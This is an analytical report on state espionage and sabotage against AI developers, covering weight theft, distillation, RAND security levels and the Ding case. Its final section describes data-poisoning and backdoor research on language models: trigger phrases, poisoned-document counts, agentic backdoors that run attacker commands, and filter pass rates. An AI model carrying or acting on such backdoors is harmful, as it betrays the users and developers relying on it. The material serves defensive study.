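The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nothing made public since then appears to have changed this. The American government's main complaint in 2026 was about distillation, which suggests that weights had not been stolen, because a company that already held a rival's weights would have little reason to send the model millions of questions. This is only weak evidence, since an intelligence service might steal weights and keep them to itself.

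Model weights have also leaked without anyone breaking in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Nothing suggests that a state was behind either leak, but once the Llama weights were online, foreign intelligence services could download them as easily as anyone else.

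A company might not notice a theft, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The owner has to detect the copying itself, and hackers have stayed inside telephone companies and utilities for months or years before anyone found them. The company may also keep a break-in from the public, as OpenAI did in 2023. Anyone who sold access to a stolen model would risk discovery, because its answers would resemble the original's, but an intelligence service that used the model only internally would run much less risk. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence that nobody is selling a stolen model than that no state has one.

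### The engineer who copied Google's supercomputer plans

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, he pasted file contents into the notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. Some press reports count 500 files, but the department raised the number to more than 1,000 when it expanded the charges in February 2025.

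The material described the chips that Google designs for AI, its systems built on graphics processors, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. It also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. It did not include a trained model. A company that obtained it would still have needed the chips, the electricity and the engineers, but could have avoided years of trial and error.

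While still at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company around June 2022, and by early 2023 he was founding his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that he had an intern scan his badge at Google while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

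On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jurors reached the verdict in three hours. His lawyers had argued that the documents he was accused of stealing did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that he had not intended to use them for his company or for China.

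In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They did not have to show that China had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reports that Chhabria had refused to dismiss the charges in an earlier order for that reason. So The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is slightly misleading when it attributes the acquittal to a failure to prove that Ding was "working for China".

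The acquittal depended largely on timing. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government, as well as his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. But he applied in late 2023, months after the copying covered by the judge's order. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's conclusion that by the last months of 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it.

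The ruling does not settle whether the Chinese state would eventually have benefited if Ding's company had succeeded. It also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt of what Ding was thinking at a particular time, and an intelligence agency would accept less. Still, after hearing 11 days of evidence, the judge found no sign that a Chinese official was behind the theft, and there is no public evidence that Google's plans ever reached one.

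On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay about $190,000 for Google's losses, plus a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026).

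MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding has appealed his conviction and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, because the department believes MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

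### North Korean workers and infected software

At least one company that builds AI products has been a victim of North Koreans who take IT jobs abroad under false identities. In June 2025, American prosecutors described a scheme that had placed such workers at more than 100 American companies, including a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. They said an accomplice abroad remotely used one of the contractor's laptops in early 2024 and took technical data covered by American arms export rules. The data would interest a foreign army even if it had nothing to do with AI, and prosecutors did not accuse the workers of stealing a model.

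The identity-security company Okta reported in 2025 that suspected North Korean applicants had also interviewed at a growing number of AI companies. Interviews don't give applicants access to company systems, so this is evidence only of interest. AI companies pay well and hire many remote workers, which would attract these applicants even if the North Korean government had not asked for AI secrets.

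In 2026, North Korean hackers inserted malicious code into Axios, a software component that developers download about 100 million times a week, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). OpenAI said in April that an automated process it used to sign its Mac apps had downloaded an infected version. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data or its intellectual property. The hackers were probably not targeting OpenAI specifically, since the same code could reach any company that used Axios.

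### Break-ins at Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Cozy Bear, the hacking group of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading some Microsoft employees' email since November 2023. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that didn't use multi-factor authentication. From there they got into the mailboxes of senior managers and of staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft later said the hackers had used information from those mailboxes to access some of its source code.

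This is a well-documented state break-in at a major AI developer, but it provides little evidence about AI espionage. Microsoft found that the hackers initially looked for information about themselves, presumably to learn how much the company knew. Microsoft also sells email and cloud services to governments worldwide, so a foreign intelligence service would want access to its systems even if the company had never trained an AI model.

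In early 2023 a hacker with no known connection to a state got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from a *New York Times* report that relied on two unnamed people. According to the report, executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

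OpenAI has not published the evidence for this belief, and even governments find it hard to establish who a hacker works for. After the break-in, an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The memo contained no evidence that China was behind the break-in. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, for reasons the two sides dispute.

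### Emails to researchers and policy experts

OpenAI was also the target of a suspected Chinese operation that failed. In October 2024 it reported that a group called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment contained malware that would have let the hackers take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the messages before they reached employees' work inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had earlier seen the same malware sent to fewer than ten people connected to a leading American AI organisation.

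*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes another campaign, which Proofpoint reported on 1 October 2026. In February, a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 pretended to be a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July, the group used the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick recipients into giving away their passwords.

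The hackers approached fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy at think tanks, universities and law firms. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to obtain technology. The published reports mention no account that the hackers broke into. The hackers used an Anthropic employee's name, which did not require breaking into the company. Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. This is reasonable evidence, but it does not identify a specific agency. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

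This is ordinary political espionage on a new subject. A negotiator who knows which chips the US government plans to restrict next has an advantage. A think-tank researcher's inbox is also easier to get into than a government department's.

### What CrowdStrike's 58% measures

In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. That category includes makers of software, chips and network equipment, so the figure doesn't show how many of the intrusions, if any, involved AI companies. It also covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw and could attribute to a state.

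The percentage also leaves out attacks by criminals, so it does not mean that China is behind most attacks on technology companies. It also does not show whether attacks on AI companies are becoming more common. CrowdStrike thought the hackers were interested in intellectual property, access to the technology companies' customers, and AI capabilities, though it described AI capabilities only as likely high-value targets. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions and benefits when companies worry about them, which is a reason to be careful with its account of motives. But through its customers it can observe many networks that few others can.

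One group in the report, Murky Panda, tried to get into more than 340 mostly American organisations by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Technology companies were among those most affected, but hackers who use this method often settle for any account they can get into.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model as the teacher, which the terms of use of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. It usually takes four steps:

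1. The company chooses a skill, such as fixing errors in computer code, and writes thousands or millions of questions that require it. Another program can generate most of them.
2. It sends the questions to the teacher through customer accounts. If the teacher's owner does not serve its country, it may buy access from resellers who hold many accounts under false names.
3. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and throws out the bad ones. For code, it can simply run each answer and see whether it works.
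4. It trains the student to produce the same answers. The student reads the teacher's answer one word or part of a word at a time, predicts what comes next, and has its weights adjusted to make the teacher's choice more likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the student was. If the student gave the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, its error score is 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1). When training raises the probability to 50%, the score falls to 0.7. Repeating this over billions of words moves the student's behaviour towards the teacher's.

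When Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015, the student model also learned from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to the answers it did not choose. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, which contains less information. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, with the student rewarded for high marks. Either way, the student's owner gets an imitation of some of the teacher's abilities, but not the teacher's weights.

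### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic published the most detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censored replies to politically sensitive questions |
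| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so no single account had to look suspicious. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

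Outsiders cannot check these figures because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But Anthropic can observe its own traffic better than anyone else can, and OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025. The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims.

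DeepSeek addressed OpenAI's earlier accusation in material published with a *Nature* article in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that the web pages used to train their base model contained some text generated by OpenAI's models, but that they had not deliberately included such text in the last stage of that training. Their statement does not address Anthropic's later claim, which concerns DeepSeek's questions to Claude.

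The American government took up the companies' complaint. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The White House promised to share intelligence about this with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors that extract key features of closed American models. China rejected the allegations.

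In September, NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their own warning. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they accuse AI companies based in China of distilling the most advanced American models. The agencies' involvement makes the claim more credible, since they can draw on more than one company's records, but it does not mean that the accused companies are intelligence services.

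### How much distillation has helped

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation contributed to their models' abilities. A rough calculation suggests that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek can account for little of what DeepSeek's models can do. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, those exchanges contain 0.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. Even MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to less than 0.2% of that amount.

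But companies teach a model specific skills late in its training, and that takes far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere greatly improved an existing model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 questions and a Google model's reasoning for each. The 150,000 exchanges could therefore have helped DeepSeek teach its model one or two skills, especially if it used Claude to grade the model's answers.

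Distillation helped less in an earlier experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers at Berkeley trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results were impressed at first, but the imitations had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and improved little on tasks the training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that building a stronger base model would help more. The two experiments are compatible because the model in the 2025 experiment was already strong and needed help with only one kind of task. Chinese companies now have strong base models, so distillation probably saves them time and money on particular skills without being the main reason for their progress. Kratsios conceded in his memo that models distilled in this way do not match the full performance of the original.

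### Is distillation state espionage?

On the public evidence, distillation is not cyber espionage. Cyber espionage involves a break-in, whereas a company that distils Claude sends questions through accounts and receives the same answers as any customer. Using false names and evading a ban on Chinese customers breaks Anthropic's rules and may break the law, but the answers are what Anthropic sells. Some critics add that American AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. This affects how much sympathy those companies deserve more than what distillation should be called.

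The link to the Chinese state is also weak. Anthropic named three companies, and the September warning also concerns companies. Google reported in February 2026 that private companies around the world and researchers had made many attempts to extract its models' abilities, but that it had seen no direct attack on its models by the state hacking groups it tracks. The companies also have a commercial motive, since good training data is expensive and a rival's model produces it cheaply.

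American officials who believe the Chinese state is involved in distillation point out that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, and that Beijing has made AI a national priority. An unnamed American official also told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services. But a company can help its government and still distil a competitor's model for its own reasons, just as Ding could steal Google's plans for his own startup. The case for state involvement would be much stronger with evidence that a ministry had chosen which skills to copy, paid for the accounts or received the collected answers, but the American government has not published any.

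## Could AI developers keep a state from stealing their models?

AI developers probably could not currently stop a capable state that made stealing their models a priority. Anthropic admits that its protections are not good enough against state hackers using advanced methods, and outside assessments rate OpenAI's protections about the same. Both companies could improve their security, but stronger measures would slow their research, and a company may not be able to implement the strongest ones alone.

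### RAND's five levels

Most of the debate uses a scale from a study of model weight security by RAND (2024), an American research institute. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The study divides attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them, and describes a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of the main requirements |
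|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Regular updates, multi-factor authentication, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central stores for the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
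| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The classes describe operations, not countries. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 class-four operations a year, but that even they reserve class five for a handful of targets. A company at SL4 might therefore keep out a class-four Chinese operation but still lose its model if Beijing made stealing it a top priority.

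At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker already has some inside access, as a disgruntled employee or with an employee's stolen login. Employees run the model through a program that doesn't let them simply copy the file, and the company tightly controls who can use that program. At SL4, the most important protections have to be built into the hardware, because a state may know of many zero-days in ordinary software. The company also checks its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. SL5 adds protection comparable to that for top-secret intelligence and requires hardware and software to be made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

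A company has to defend against many kinds of attack at once. RAND counted 38, in nine families:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing passwords
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI
- eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks
- entering buildings or tampering with devices
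- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

The list also includes distillation, among the AI-specific attacks. Strong protection against one family of attacks does little against the others. An excellent firewall, for example, does not help if an engineer accepts a bribe.

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. According to RAND's (2024) press release about the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume a victim with only SL1 security, so they overstate the danger to a company with better defences.

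The upper security levels are more informed guesses than tested standards. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, but some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement is hard to settle from past operations because many of the most advanced ones never become public.

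### What a limit on outgoing data buys

One SL4 measure is to limit the speed of outgoing connections, so that a thief needs longer to send out a model. A trillion-weight model of 2 terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time in seconds. A thief could first round each weight to half a byte, which makes the file a quarter of the size and usually reduces the model's ability only a little.

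| Limit on outgoing data | Full model (2 terabytes) | Rounded model (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

With the first limit, a thief could finish the theft while the staff were at home. With the second, the security team would have several days to nearly three weeks to notice a steady flow of data to an unfamiliar address. The limit has to be in the hardware because an intruder with an administrator's password could change a software setting.

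The limit only delays a theft, and someone has to use that time to stop it. Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for at least five years, and an intruder that patient could wait 185 days. The limit also doesn't protect a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, or stop an employee from walking out with a drive. Code and research notes are far smaller than weights. At 10 megabits a second, an intruder could copy out 100 megabytes of code in 80 seconds.

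A popular model is harder to protect in this way because it has to send out a lot of data. Suppose customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the model. If the company spreads the work over 100 groups of machines and limits each to 10 megabits a second, the service has enough capacity. But an intruder who controls all 100 groups could take a different hundredth of the weights from each and have the whole model in 4.4 hours.

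This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits look most promising for a model the company has not released yet, since few people need its answers and any large flow of data is suspicious.

The experts agreed much more about confidential computing. This technology keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip, where even the machine's administrator should not be able to read them. In 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use with AI models.

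### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3.

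Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne. It added that it says little publicly about its security to avoid helping attackers. Both points are fair. Assessors without inside access may miss secret defences, but they may also miss a forgotten server or an unlocked door, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than RAND assessed. OpenAI and RAND did not answer Reuters' questions.

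Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the rating, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security. It published a risk report on 14 August that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Gupta's summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic said its existing protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic also said that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. That claim is weaker evidence, because Anthropic knows less about its rivals than about itself and benefits from the comparison.

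The phrase "sophisticated insiders" may cover more people than it seems. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy used it for anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Critics argued that this could include employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, though the critics and Anthropic disagreed about how many such people there were.

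In *Security*, an older talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker likewise guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that the companies had not published their levels.

Google, xAI and Meta are harder to place on the scale. Google told an American government agency in 2024 that it saw a growing threat of theft and was working to set up an expert committee to control access to its models, according to Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*. In a 2025 risk framework, xAI claimed that its security could keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, which is roughly the aim of SL3. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so a state wouldn't need to steal those.

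### What stronger protection would cost

The companies could still do a lot without new technology. In its 2024 press release, RAND listed seven priorities, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats. RAND said none was in wide use and companies could carry out all seven within a year.

Beyond that, the measures start to interfere with the work. Researchers improve a model by running it, changing it and comparing versions, often many times a day. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a few dozen people or fewer had access, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical. A well-designed program that let researchers use the weights without copying them would ease the conflict somewhat. Full isolation is harder to reconcile with a commercial product, because customers have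 to reach the model over the internet. Even RAND's SL5 makes an exception for the copies that serve customers, and RAND recommended developing special hardware that could run those copies without releasing the weights.

Anthropic's experience suggests that better security can delay new models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main reasons were better security for the weights and better alignment (making the model behave as people intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to build computing systems that protect the weights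 better and to move technical staff to security and safety work.

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of such a lead. Part of the delay is for alignment, so security alone may account for less than the full six weeks. Anthropic does not claim that the new systems will bring it to SL4 or SL5.

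### Help and pressure from governments

A developer pays the full cost of strong security, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and the developer could still sell its model afterwards. *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies therefore lack the incentive to reach SL5, which could take five years of research. It recommends that companies partner with the government, but warns that government involvement has its own risks.

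Several former officials agree that AI companies need both help and pressure. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. Amodei has asked for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones, at least within the country that enforces them.

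*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest list of proposals, ranked by more than 20 experts and officials. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, and better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports came second. Confidential computing was fourth, joint public and private investment sixth, security audits seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended a similar module two years earlier, which suggests that the most important piece of SL5 still did not exist.

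Three of the authors would profit from these recommendations because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers. Two of the three are co-founders who own part of it. The paper discloses this, and RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check whether the conflict of interest had influenced the results. The sources also agree with one another, but they are not independent. Two people who wrote the agenda also wrote RAND's 2024 study and, if Anthropic is right, RAND made the assessments behind the December ratings.

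The agenda also proposes vetting people who have access to sensitive AI systems. Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's supercomputer plans, began copying files only about three years after he joined, which suggests that a single check at hiring would miss some thieves. Continuous monitoring for unusual copying would have had a better chance of catching him. But Ding took documents, and RAND's levels concentrate on weights, partly because a model's design is much harder to protect. Many employees need to know the design, and any of them could memorize it and leave.

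Turning RAND's levels into law would also be awkward, because RAND offered them as a guide and warned that a prescriptive framework can distract a company from its own weaknesses. A company could pass an audit of every item on the SL3 list and still have a forgotten copy of its weights on a research server. A mandatory standard would therefore need testers who try to steal the weights, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards.

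### If open models catch up anyway

Some people doubt that this effort is worthwhile, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, soon produce something similar. In April 2026 Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models were about six months from matching the leading models at finding software flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. If he is right, a state that stole a leading model would keep that advantage for only about six months. RAND itself says that once a company has published a model, there is no value in protecting particular copies.

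Six months could be enough to do serious damage, however. A state that got the best tool for finding flaws before others did could break into many networks while their owners were still repairing them, and keep footholds there after similar models became widely available. If it kept its access to the developer's systems, it would also get each new model and so stay six months ahead of the public. That lead would grow if companies or governments decided that models had become too dangerous to publish.

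The objection is more convincing about timing. If SL5 takes five years to build, it will come too late to protect today's models, and it makes little sense to spend heavily on guarding a model that open models have nearly matched. Developers would do better to protect new models most strictly before release, when their lead over open models is longest and the fewest people need access, and to relax that protection as comparable models become public.

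## Could a state sabotage AI models or the data centres that run them?

A capable state could probably disable a data centre for a while, and would find this easier than corrupting a leading AI model in a useful way. Drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Nobody has publicly documented a state backdoor in a leading Western model, but researchers have planted backdoors in smaller models, and a pro-Russian network seems to be trying to influence what chatbots tell people.

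A saboteur could attack a model's behaviour, the training run that produces it, or the buildings, power and chips it needs.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Much of that data comes from the public web, so an attacker may not have to break into any system. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as an unusual phrase. Suppose Alder Valley Water, the invented utility, uses an AI model to write software for its pumps. A model with a backdoor could write sound code for other projects but leave a security hole whenever a project mentions a water utility.

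A language model learns by predicting the next word, so a few hundred training documents in which the same behaviour follows a strange phrase can make the model more likely to behave that way after the phrase. Training on ordinary documents does little to undo this because they never contain the phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase may see nothing wrong.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed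 into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. With repeats and different amounts of clean data, they trained 72 models in total.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data made models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The same number worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

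Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without training the models further. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Can a backdoor survive later training?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a state could sabotage AI models. The researchers poisoned the web text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker whenever a trigger appeared. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the largest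 model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of the test requests, compared with 13% for the smallest. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's figure was only about 10%.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tests, so a company checking only their abilities would not have noticed the problem. But the experiment used far more poison than the 250-document one: 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), compared with about 420,000. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens.

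*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but it barely affected their backdoor. One likely reason is that this data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly contradicts the first backdoor but has little to do with the second.

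In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. Later training removed most of this bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, perhaps because later training rarely affects a behaviour that stays dormant. All of these models are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to those.

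### Who could plant one

Graf and colleagues also used a simulation, without posting anything on real sites, to estimate how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that remove low-quality material. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000. Automated software could do that, but 250 short comments contain only about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment, so they might not be enough.

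People without state backing have already got material designed to disrupt AI training into data that developers use. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that opponents of AI use to waste the time of data-collecting programs or feed them faulty text. It found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and one in a finished training dataset. Filters did little to stop false content. One tool produced computer code that was defective in about two thirds of cases, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filter, almost the same rate as for real code. The study did not show that material from these tools had changed a commercial model.

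*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) groups attacks by the access they need. Anyone can try to poison the public web text used in the first stage of training, but they cannot control whether their text gets through the filters or has the intended effect. Later training mostly uses private data, so poisoning it usually requires an insider or a break-in. An attacker with that access can study the filters and write material to get past them. However, some companies also train on users' ratings of answers, which outsiders could manipulate.

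They consider states the most likely attackers because states have strategic motives, large budgets and experience of sabotaging other technologies, while criminals have easier ways to make money. The main deterrent for states is the risk of getting caught. Their judgment is reasonable, but it is not based on a count of attacks on AI models. The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, which attacked machines rather than AI models. They also think states are unlikely to try to make models less capable until AI matters more to weapons.

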